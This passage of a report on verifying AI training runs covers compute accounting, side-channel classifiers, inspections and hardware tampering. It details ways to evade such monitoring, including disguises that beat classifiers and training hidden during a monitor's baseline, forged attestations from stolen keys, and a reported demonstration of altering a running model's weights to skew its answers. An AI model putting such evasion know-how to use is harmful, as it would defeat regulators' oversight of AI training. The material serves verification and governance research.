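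They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this. They presumably mean that nobody has done it using the GPU's own arithmetic, because they also describe VeriLoRA, a system that uses whole numbers and proves fine-tuning steps on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds each.

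Even a working version would share the main weakness of replay. If the reviewer challenged 720 random steps, ten false steps would still have a 99% chance of going undetected.

### When the model generates its own training data

Several of these methods require the developer to commit to its data before training. In Shavit's version, the chip's firmware logs a hash of the data and settings at the start. The developer can't design a false dataset to match a later snapshot, because it has to commit to the dataset before the snapshot exists.

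This does not work for reinforcement learning on text that the model generates during the run, because that text does not exist on day 1 and so cannot be hashed then. Shavit leaves this problem open, Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it for later work.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large blocks. The developer hashes each block before training on it and uses the hash to set a new random order for the data. But the developer still knows the current weights when it assembles the block, so in reinforcement learning it could generate thousands of answers and keep only those that push the model in a forbidden direction.

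A reviewer could respond by replaying the text generation as well as the training. If the log includes the prompts and random numbers, the recorded weights should produce the same text on a machine that repeats calculations exactly. The reviewer could then check that the developer kept the answers required by the approved selection rule. But the reviewer can't regenerate training data that comes from outside the model, such as search results or ratings by people, and would need separate evidence of where it came from.

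## Finding work that was left out of the log

Replay tests the records a developer submits, but a developer can also train a model and submit no record of it. Suppose the example developer owns 20,000 H100s. It uses 8,192 for the approved run and says the other 11,808 only serve finished models to customers. In fact, it uses 1,000 of those to train a second model on forbidden data for 30 days. The records of the approved run are all true, so checking them would not reveal the second model.

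Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two parts: hidden work on chips the developer has listed, and chips missing from the list. Most technical methods deal with the listed chips and assume the list is complete.

### Making a missing certificate show

Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to expose a workload certificate that the developer deleted or withheld. All four need secure boot to keep the certificate software running on every chip.

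Each chip stores a running count of its certificates and signs the total together with the reviewer's nonce, so the reviewer can tell whether any certificates are missing from the log. The count should include certificates still in progress, or the developer could hide a job by never finishing its certificate. The chip could keep the count in fuses, which it can burn but not restore. The storage must have room for every certificate the chip will issue, because the counter would otherwise overflow and restart from zero. The count doesn't show how large a missing job was, since a two-minute test and a 30-day run each add one.

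**Memory that never loses power.** The chip keeps the certificates themselves in ordinary memory. Its software could show that the power stayed on by recording the time since start-up, or by storing a password that the reviewer sent encrypted at start-up and returning it later. A power cut erases everything in this memory, so the reviewer would learn that records were lost but not what they contained. Among 20,000 chips, faults and repairs would regularly erase records, so a dishonest developer could cut the power deliberately and blame a fault.

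**Chip-hours.** Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job took, and the reviewer compares the total with the chip-hours available from all the chips the developer owns. Over 30 days, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and the hidden run uses 720,000 of them, or 5%. If the developer says its chips were busy almost all the time, it can account for those hours only by submitting the missing certificates. But it could claim that the 1,000 chips used for the hidden run were idle, so the reviewer needs separate evidence of activity, such as readings from an electricity meter on each server. The developer might also distort the count by overclocking its chips (running them faster than their rated speed).

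**Chips that slow down.** The chip sends out its certificates and slows itself down if a signed acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time. Withholding a certificate would soon make the chip nearly useless. But whoever signs the acknowledgements could disable a developer's computers, and a fault in the reviewer's server could stop an honest developer's run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the developer's own chips could sign instead, while the reviewer monitors all communication with them. The reviewer would then see every request without being able to block any.

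### Matching chip-hours to declared work

A reviewer who doesn't trust the chips to report their own hours can estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The approved run used 8,192 chips for 50 days, or 9.8 million chip-hours. At the plan's 40% utilization, its 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would have needed all of them. But if the reviewer thinks a competent developer could reach 50%, the same operations might have needed only 7.9 million. The remaining chip-hours, about 2 million, would be enough for almost three hidden runs of 720,000 chip-hours each.

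Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the hardware and the program. They recommend assuming a high figure, so that a developer can't hide work by being more efficient than expected. An honest but inefficient developer would then fail the check. They suggest the reviewer could help that developer improve its code. A dishonest developer could also inflate its declared work by claiming to have run a job more times than it did, or by adding useless calculations to the submitted code and leaving them out of the real run.

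An electricity meter measures energy as well as hours, and every operation uses some energy, but even a perfect meter would not rule out all hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much could go undetected. The energy used by an operation depends on the numbers involved, their format, where the chip stores them and the supply voltage, all of which the developer controls. The developer can run the declared work with little energy, let the reviewer assume that it needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

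Hidden work is measured as a fraction of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. On NVIDIA A100s, the worst-case bound was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The bound assumes the best value of every quantity for the cheater, and there might be no single schedule that achieves them all. However, an actual schedule that matched the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. With the largest set of added restrictions, which included letting the reviewer repeat the declared work under the observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

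If those fractions applied to the example cluster over 50 days, 0.41 would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the approved run. Even 0.059 would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15% of the approved run. A meter can show that supposedly idle servers were busy, but it is a poor way to measure how much work was done by servers that the developer admits were running.

### How many chips to inspect

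Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the weight snapshots stored on them. If a snapshot comes from a run the developer never reported, the developer has no true training transcript to explain it without admitting to the run. The number of chips to inspect in each period is

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

| Term | Meaning | Value for the hidden run |
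|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each period | 48 |
| *p* | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Operations in the hidden run | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | Most operations one chip can do in a day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| *C* | Chips the developer owns | 20,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |

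The smallest number of chips that could complete the run in the time available is *H* / *aT*, here 1,000. Dividing by *C* gives a 5% chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. Chips take snapshots at random moments, so a chip that took part has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of having taken at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 4.75% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 48 inspections all find nothing is just under 10%. The last factor, *T*ₘ / *T*, accounts for spreading the inspections over several periods if the run lasts longer than one.

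| Change to the example | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| 99% chance of catching the run | 95 |
| One snapshot per chip every 100 days instead of every 10 | 177 |
| Hidden run on 100 chips instead of 1,000 | 484 |

Repeating 48 inspections every 30 days comes to 584 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the developer brings them to a central site. In Shavit's calculations, using fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for less time raises the chance of detection.

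The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently, so they should examine one chip in each of 48 servers rather than all eight GPUs in each of six. If the hidden run filled 125 of the developer's 2,500 servers, six servers chosen at random would have only a 26% chance of including one of them.

Shavit also gives a table of inspections per year for models of different sizes. Its caption sets *T* at 30 days, but the formula reproduces the table's figures only if the run lasts one year and the inspection period is 30 days. With those settings, the formula gives the table's figure of 243 inspections a year for a developer with 1,000 chips and a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 30-day run would give about 230. The difference is small here, but some of the table's larger models could not be trained in 30 days on the number of chips listed.

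If a rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice *H*. The hidden run is forbidden from its first step, so it doesn't raise this problem. Several companies could each lend a few chips to a shared run, so that a sample from any one company's chips would probably miss it. A regulator could instead sample from all their chips as if one company owned them.

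### Signals from the chip's own sensors

No chipmaker sells firmware that takes snapshots, so other evidence of activity is more useful for now. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine standard GPU readings and was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training periods across nine types of GPU.

The classifier has a false-alarm rate of about 3%, so if errors were evenly spread, the developer's 11,808 other chips would set off about a million false alarms a day. Daily totals for each chip would still separate training from permitted work easily, because the classifier would flag a chip running undisguised training about 2,850 times a day and one doing permitted work 88 times. But real errors are likely to cluster, because an unusual but permitted program might look like training all day.

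Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The table shows how often the classifier detected a disguise it had not seen, after training on other disguises.

| Disguise | Detected |
|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip is | 59–100% |
| Using little memory, or imitating other programs | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference on one GPU | 87–100% |
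| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 100% |
| Designing the disguise with a copy of the previous classifier | 43–87% |

In the hardest case, the disguised program ran the classifier on itself and switched to other work whenever the estimated chance that it was training reached 30%. The classifier did best on work spread over multiple GPUs, as a hidden run on 1,000 chips would be, but the tests used no more than eight at once.

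These results apply most directly to a cloud company watching its customers, because the company controls the software that collects the readings. A developer that runs its own machines could replay readings from a day of permitted work, and a better classifier would not detect this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the chip must protect and sign the readings, and secure boot must protect the monitoring program.

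### Signals the developer does not report

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measures current without relying on the developer's software, using the reviewer's own coil around a GPU's power cables. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings of an H200. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads.

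The study then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier only on the other three. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid brief sessions of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this one 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in current when the chip updates the weights raised that to at least 98%.

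The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%. At those rates, the hidden run would take 42 to 98 days instead of 30, which would give inspectors more time to find it. The main drawbacks are that the study used a single GPU and that the reviewer would have to install thousands of coils and protect them from tampering.

Kimpson's monitor uses a similar coil but needs no examples of training. The reviewer first records the current during declared work, such as inference and idling, and later looks for current that differs from those recordings. In a test on one GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

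The weakness is the first recording. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, and the reviewer will notice the mistake. But if the developer secretly trains while the reviewer is recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and give no warning. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. Testing the monitor with known training didn't expose this fault, because it still flagged undisguised training.

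*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes another check for hidden work, in which a reviewer sends a GPU large calculations whose answers are easy to verify and measures how long it takes to return them. A GPU that is secretly doing other work should answer late. The calculations are hard to hand off to an ordinary processor, but the reviewer must also make sure that a spare GPU isn't answering. The tests also use time that the GPU could spend on real work.

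A meter for the whole building is much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps, which inference lacks. But the building's power equipment can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, which removes the signal if the training rhythm falls in that band. In the example, the approved run would also produce a strong rhythm.

None of these classifiers can identify which model a chip is training. They help with the 11,808 chips that should not be training, but the reviewer already expects to see training on the 8,192 approved chips. They could also miss part of a hidden reinforcement learning run. Generating answers for a model to learn from is inference, so the listed chips could do that while a smaller unlisted cluster updated the weights.

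### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. In the hidden run, 125 servers would have to exchange weight changes, while servers that answer customers mostly exchange text. A tap between servers could reveal the extra traffic without relying on the servers' own reports.

nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that engineers can add taps to existing data centers at several levels of the network. Taps on the links between individual GPUs would show the most, but Baker and colleagues consider them very difficult to build because those links are so fast and their designs are proprietary. Taps between servers are easier. A run confined to one server would not show up on them, though, and each could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so the reviewer would have to store random samples or hashes.

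*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic between a data center and the outside world. This guards against removing the results of hidden training, but does not directly prevent the training itself. Sending out a 400-gigabyte model, the size of the one in the example, would take 32 seconds on a typical 100-gigabit-per-second link, and the reviewer could ask what the data was. The developer could avoid that question by using the model only inside the data center, hiding the weights in ordinary traffic, or carrying them out on a drive.

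A tap also can't read encrypted traffic. A developer using confidential computing would have to share its keys with equipment that both sides trust, or turn off encryption between servers. Even if the traffic is readable, proving that a cluster ran only its declared program is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that combines taps with other checks. Trusted computers repeat a random sample of the recorded work, and the reviewer compares the total recorded work with the cluster's resources. The reviewer can also have the cluster's memory wiped. Baker and colleagues describe a related test in which a tap sends a server enough random data to fill most of its memory, then has the server send it back. A server that returns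 all of the data has little room left for a hidden model.

### Chips that no list contains

If the hidden run used chips missing from the developer's list, inspectors could examine all 20,000 listed chips without finding it. The reviewer therefore needs a way to check that the list is complete.

Inspections can reveal that a developer no longer has some of its listed chips. Shavit proposes that an inspector request a chip by its serial number and confirm that the developer presents that chip. If the developer had secretly sold or moved 1,000 of its 20,000 chips, 45 random requests would have a 90% chance of including a missing one. To find chips that were never on the list, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. A domestic regulator could start with chipmakers' sales records, but might lose track of chips that changed hands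 several times.

Older chips are harder to trace. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that logging needs, and that governments might not be able to find the chips. A reviewer therefore can't rule out runs small enough to fit on chips that remain untraced. At 40% utilization, 1,000 unlisted A100s could do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, over a quarter of the example run.

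The developer could also rent chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies use their allocation logs to add up each customer's computation and compare the total with the accelerator-hours they billed. A customer could divide a run among several providers, so the providers would need to share information. A domestic regulator can require this of providers in its own country, but may have no authority over a foreign one. It could still check the developer's accounts for payments to foreign providers, but these wouldn't appear if another company paid the bill.

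Staff may be the best source of information about a cluster that appears in no records. Baker and colleagues point out that building and running one involves suppliers, maintenance workers and accountants as well as AI engineers, any of whom might report it. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, as Ansari notes, but they can't show whether the machines inside are training a model or simulating the climate. The images would be even less useful if the developer put its 125 servers in a rented room at a data center the regulator already knew about.

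## Tampering with chips and records, and how it shows

A developer that can't keep a cluster off the reviewer's list could instead tamper with the listed chips so that they sign false records. How hard this is depends on what the developer has to control. The table runs from tampering that any server owner can attempt to tampering that needs help from inside a chip factory.

| What the tamperer needs | What it could falsify | What it costs | What trace it leaves |
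|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the host software | Step counts, dataset names, activity readings and anything else the host writes | Some programming | A wrong hash in the host processor's report, if the host uses confidential computing; otherwise only conflicts with other records |
| A flaw in firmware | The chip's own counts, snapshots and limits | Months of expert work to find, but little to reuse on other chips | Possibly none, if the change comes after the chip has hashed its firmware |
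| Physical access to the board | The host processor's signed report, and so the workload certificate | Under $1,000 in equipment, plus work on each server | An opened case and time offline |
| The chipmaker's signing keys | Approval for false firmware, or reports from chips that don't exist | A theft, a leak or a corrupt insider | A firmware hash or a chip identity that is missing from older records |
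| A part altered in manufacture | Anything the chip signs | Help from the designer or factory, long before the run | None in the signed evidence, but a difference in the chip's physical layout |

### Control of the host

A developer that owns its servers controls the host. It could alter NVIDIA's kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, to make a busy GPU seem idle. The GPU's attestation would not reveal this. According to an answer to the NVIDIA developer forum question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, its VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads, but NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A reviewer could easily mistake a successful "driver" result for a check of the kernel driver.

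The host processor's attestation has to cover the driver instead, so a workload certificate from an NVIDIA cluster depends on Intel's or AMD's security as much as on NVIDIA's.

Servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Eclypsium, a hardware security company, warned that flaws in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers could let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor. The attacker could then control all the software on the server, as well as training datasets and results.

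Researchers found many more flaws of this kind in 2026. In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and 120,000 more on internal networks. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source version of this firmware, that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges. In October, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported a flaw in the firmware that starts a server's main processor.

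A developer can log in to its own BMC without exploiting a flaw. These discoveries matter to a reviewer mainly because an outsider could also have altered the records, so tampering is no longer clear evidence against the developer. A dishonest developer could also blame an intruder who never existed. The approved plan could limit this excuse by setting a deadline for installing security updates and having each server send its signed records to the reviewer within minutes.

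### The Eclypsium demonstration

On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration, made in partnership with NVIDIA, of what an attacker could do to a running model. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, says such a compromise can affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium researchers remotely changed a model's weights, raising the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but said that other hardware was also vulnerable. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

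*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host as the easiest target, though attackers could also get in through memory controllers, management processors and other devices. Eclypsium's report, quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (International Business Times, 2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the files that were checked and loaded and the running state that produces the answers.

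The demonstration used finished models, but the gap also exists during training. If someone altered the example model's weights in memory between steps 300,000 and 300,001, a chained log would show the mismatch. If they altered the weights during step 300,000, before the software had hashed the result, the log would be consistent, and only replaying that step would expose the change.

According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. The reply is most convincing for GPUs in confidential mode, which block outside access to their memory. A developer that trains with confidential mode off doesn't have that protection.

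### Firmware limits and the people who own the chips

Shavit cited NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for firmware that restricts what a chip's owner can do. In February 2021, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that it limited to half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. The next month, NVIDIA mistakenly published a test driver that removed the limit. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash was offering software that restored full speed.

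NVIDIA also sold a card for miners, the CMP 170HX, which used the same chip design as the A100 with most of its computing power and memory disabled. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a hacker conference in Darmstadt that September, reported unlocking 200 trillion operations per second and 64 gigabytes of memory on a card that had offered 8 or 10 gigabytes. This was possible because the limits were set in firmware rather than by fuses or defects on the chip.

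A regulator whose inventory listed these cards by their advertised speed would badly underestimate their computing power. At 40% utilization, 1,000 unlocked cards could do about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

Like a miner, a developer whose chips log training in firmware would have physical access to the chip and a reason to defeat the logging. Unlike a miner, who only needed the card to run faster, the developer would also need the chip to keep passing the reviewer's checks. Measured start-up makes that difficult on Hopper chips, but A100-generation chips lack it.

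A flaw that let someone change the firmware after the chip had hashed it would be more serious, because the next report could still contain the approved hash. Once the chipmaker had fixed the flaw, the reviewer could refuse reports from the flawed version, but earlier work would be in doubt even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

### From flaws in SGX to a device on the memory bus

Intel's SGX, the protected environment that Duddu and colleagues used for their proof of training, has failed repeatedly since its launch in 2015. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that SGX processors used to sign attestations. Intel issued updates, but in 2020 the SGAxe attack extracted attestation keys again. After another flaw, ÆPIC Leak, became public in 2022, researchers showed they could have used it to obtain the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX to keep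 transactions private. By then, Intel had dropped SGX from new desktop and laptop processors but kept it in servers.

These attacks used software, and Intel could respond with updates and new keys. Attacks published in fall 2025 used physical access instead. WireTap and Battering RAM broke the protection of servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then extended the attack to DDR5, the type in current servers.

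The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for *TEE.fail* consisted of off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $1,000. The *TEE.fail* researchers extracted secrets from machines with Intel TDX and with AMD's SEV-SNP, including a recent AMD feature called Ciphertext Hiding. They sometimes obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They then used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running GPU work with no protection.

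The researchers didn't need the GPU's own key for this. NVIDIA's evidence about a GPU's identity and firmware could be accurate while the evidence about the host was false. In the example, the developer could use a stolen processor key to sign a statement that certificate software 3c19 had hashed the data and supervised the training, when another program had done the work. Such a forgery undermines the workload certificate, the evidence the reviewer most needs.

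The forged report would have a valid signature, but each stolen key belongs to a particular processor. If the developer used one key to sign for many servers, the reviewer would see the same processor identity on all of them. To avoid repeating an identity anywhere in the example cluster, the developer would have to open all 1,024 servers. The equipment would cost little, but the work would take a lot of labor, and the technicians would know that something unusual was happening.

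The processor makers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel (2025) named its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected, and said that its protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes these attacks. In a conformity check, someone other than the developer therefore has to provide the physical protection that the chipmakers assume.

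### What researchers found on GPUs in 2026

Attacks on GPU memory also improved in 2026, though the published targets were gaming and workstation cards. Rowhammer attacks let a program corrupt memory that it has no permission to change. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which changing one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) covers two later attacks. One of them, GeForge, changed 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, and gave the attacker complete control of the host in a demonstration on the RTX 3060.

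NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the defense against Rowhammer, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). In August, an attack called GPUThor got past it. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GPUThor, too, took control of the host.

All these cards use GDDR6 memory. The H100 and NVIDIA's data-center Blackwell chips use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, so the results don't directly apply to them. None of these attacks extracted a signing key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, but they weaken the assumption that a program on a GPU can do only what it is permitted to do. The reviewer allows the developer's own training code to run beside the certificate software, and a similar flaw in a data-center chip might let that code alter the certificate software or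 its records.

### Stolen keys and altered parts

Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware signing key could sign firmware that keeps no log, and every chip that trusts the key would run it. The firmware would pass a signature check, but its hash would not match any of the reference values a reviewer had saved for NVIDIA's releases. To add a matching value, the thief would also need the key that signs the reference values, and the false value would still be missing from the reviewer's older copies.

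The key used to sign the chips' certificates would be even more useful to a thief, who could use it to create certificates for chips that don't exist. These fake chips would pass the certificate checks, but they would have no sales record, and no one could show them to an inspector.

Attackers sometimes steal signing keys from large companies. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals soon used to make malware look legitimate. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its GPUs. The leaked certificates weren't for signing GPU firmware, so the breach shows the risk but isn't an example of chip tampering.

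In 2023, a ransomware group leaked keys from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks firmware at start-up. More than 100 MSI products relied on them. Boot Guard fixes its trusted key permanently in the hardware, so MSI couldn't simply replace the keys on machines it had already sold.

A part altered during manufacture is harder still to detect. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels. Attestation can expose a simple counterfeit, which has no key certified by the chipmaker, but not a genuine chip with a hidden circuit, because that chip's key and certificate would be real. Adding such a circuit requires access to the design or the factory months or years before the training run. Few AI companies have that access, but a company that designs its own accelerators does.

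### Reasons for doubt

Baker and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the security of AI chips. Hardware security has a mixed track record, outsiders have done little testing of AI chips, chipmakers put performance first, and some flaws can't be patched. Intel's SGX supports two of these points. Early SGX processors checked protected memory for tampering but could protect only about 128 megabytes. Intel's later server processors protect far more memory with weaker checks. This suits customers with large workloads but makes physical attacks easier.

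In 2018, a flaw became public in the permanent start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. No update could repair the consoles already sold, and Nintendo had to use corrected chips in new ones. A similar flaw in an accelerator could make the reports from thousands of chips worthless to a reviewer, in a cluster too expensive to replace.

Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that some products have improved. NVIDIA, for example, added an on-chip root of trust and measured start-up after the A100. Outside testing has improved as well. NVIDIA received the security findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) before publication, and it worked with Eclypsium on its demonstration. But *TEE.fail* extracted secrets even from machines that used Ciphertext Hiding, which was also an improvement. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip checks to remain open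 to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

### Making tampering visible

Chips and records may not need to be tamper-proof if the reviewer is likely to find traces of tampering. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency can't stop a government from removing nuclear material, but its seals, cameras and inspections make it risky to do so secretly.

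For the example cluster, the reviewer could combine several measures:

1. Before day 1, inspectors open each server, compare its boards with reference photographs, and close the case with a numbered seal. The surface of each seal has a random pattern that is hard to copy.
2. Cameras under the reviewer's control watch the racks and the doors. They show who approached a server and when, without recording what is on its screens.
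3. When a technician has to break a seal, the reviewer records the reason, watches the repair, and adds a new seal.
4. At unpredictable times, inspectors check seals and open some of the servers.
5. A laboratory takes apart a few GPUs and host processors and compares their internal layouts with the chipmaker's design.

The initial inspection is essential because a seal would otherwise protect any device already inside. Even if the server is clean, the developer could have extracted its processor's key earlier and removed the equipment. The reviewer could reduce this risk by sealing the server and then requiring an update that gives the processor new attestation keys, as Intel did after earlier SGX failures. A key stolen before the update should then no longer produce acceptable reports.

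Regular seal checks also limit how much evidence the reviewer has to discard. If inspectors find a broken seal on day 40 and last saw it intact on day 30, that server's reports from those 10 days are in doubt. Without the day 30 check, the reports from all 40 days would be in doubt.

Legitimate repairs will break many seals. When a server fails during a run, a technician may have to open it within minutes, before an inspector can arrive. For one server, a camera recording and the old seal could be enough evidence that the repair was legitimate. If the developer reported urgent repairs on 50 servers in a week, the reviewer should have the removed parts examined. Spare servers need seals too, because a developer could tamper with them in storage and then use them as replacements.

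Taking chips apart destroys them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, examining 10 GPUs would cost $300,000 in hardware, compared with roughly $250 million for 8,192 GPUs. Laboratory time and access to the chip's design would probably be harder to arrange. A well-sealed server enclosure could reduce the need for such tests, but Baker and colleagues still list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof ones as an open task.

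### Would this deter a domestic company?

A company that thinks only about money would compare what it gains from an undetected violation with what it loses if the reviewer finds out. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of discovery, cheating has a negative expected value when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a forbidden run would earn an established company $1 billion, and discovery would cost it $9 billion in fines, lost customers and lost permission to train. A 10% chance of discovery is then enough to make cheating a bad bet. A smaller chance would probably deter managers who could go to prison.

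Tampering with the whole cluster would be far more likely to be discovered than tampering with a few servers. The developer would have to open 1,024 servers despite the seals and cameras, and any of the technicians, engineers and managers involved might report it. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If a small team tampered with five servers, opening 45 servers at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding one of the five, but those five would provide only 0.5% of the cluster's computing power.

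The same calculation is less reassuring for a start-up that expects to fail without the forbidden model. If it has only $250 million to lose, the chance of discovery has to exceed 80% to deter it. A reviewer could increase the potential loss by requiring a large deposit or insurance before the run, or by making managers personally liable. Tamper-evident hardware is also weaker against a company that makes its own accelerators, because the company can build in a hidden circuit without breaking any seals. The reviewer would then need laboratory tests of the chips or evidence from equipment made by another company.

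Detection can also come too late. If inspectors find a broken seal after day 50, a regulator can punish the developer but may not be able to recover a copy of the model that left the building on day 30. If violating a plan could cause serious harm within days, the reviewer would need to check seals and records during the run, and the plan would have to let the reviewer stop training while someone investigates.

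## Carrying out a domestic conformity check with today's hardware

The example developer could do about half of a full conformity check today with the H100s already in its data center. The table lists all the steps of the check in order. "Engineering work" means that researchers have shown the method on a smaller scale, or that existing chips could probably support it, but someone still has to build the version this run needs.

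| Stage | Step | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The developer lodges hashes of the program, container, settings, data files and starting weights | Now |
| Before | The developer lists the identity and firmware version of all 20,000 chips it owns, including spares | Now |
| Before | The reviewer reads the code and samples the data | Now, though a skilled developer could disguise some things |
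| Before | Inspectors photograph and seal the servers and install power meters | Now |
| Start | Every GPU, NVSwitch and host processor answers the reviewer's nonce | Now |
| Start | Software joins the 1,024 server reports into one signed list of members | Engineering work |
| Start | Protected links carry training traffic directly between servers | Newer chips than the H100 |
| During | The training software sends a signed entry for each step to the reviewer's server | Engineering work |
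| During | The reviewer sends unannounced attestation requests | Now |
| During | Firmware takes weight snapshots at random moments | Engineering work by the chipmaker |
| During | Each chip signs a running total of its operations | New chips |
| End | Certificate software hashes and signs the final weights | Engineering work |
| After | The reviewer replays a sample of the steps | Engineering work |
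| After | The reviewer matches chip-hours to declared work | Now, but only roughly |
| After | Inspectors check seals and serial numbers | Now |

From the steps that are possible now, the reviewer would learn which chips the developer has, what firmware they run, and what the developer promised to do with them. Most of the steps that connect those chips to the finished model still need engineering work. If the run started tomorrow, the reviewer would have signed evidence about the hardware but would rely largely on the developer's own software for the training record.

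### Deadlines during the run

The reviewer's server should receive each log entry soon after the step it describes and record its arrival time. Otherwise, the developer could rewrite the entry for step 300,000 in week six, once it knew what the reviewer was asking about. At an assumed one kilobyte per entry, the 720,000 entries total only 720 megabytes. The underlying data and weights stay with the developer.

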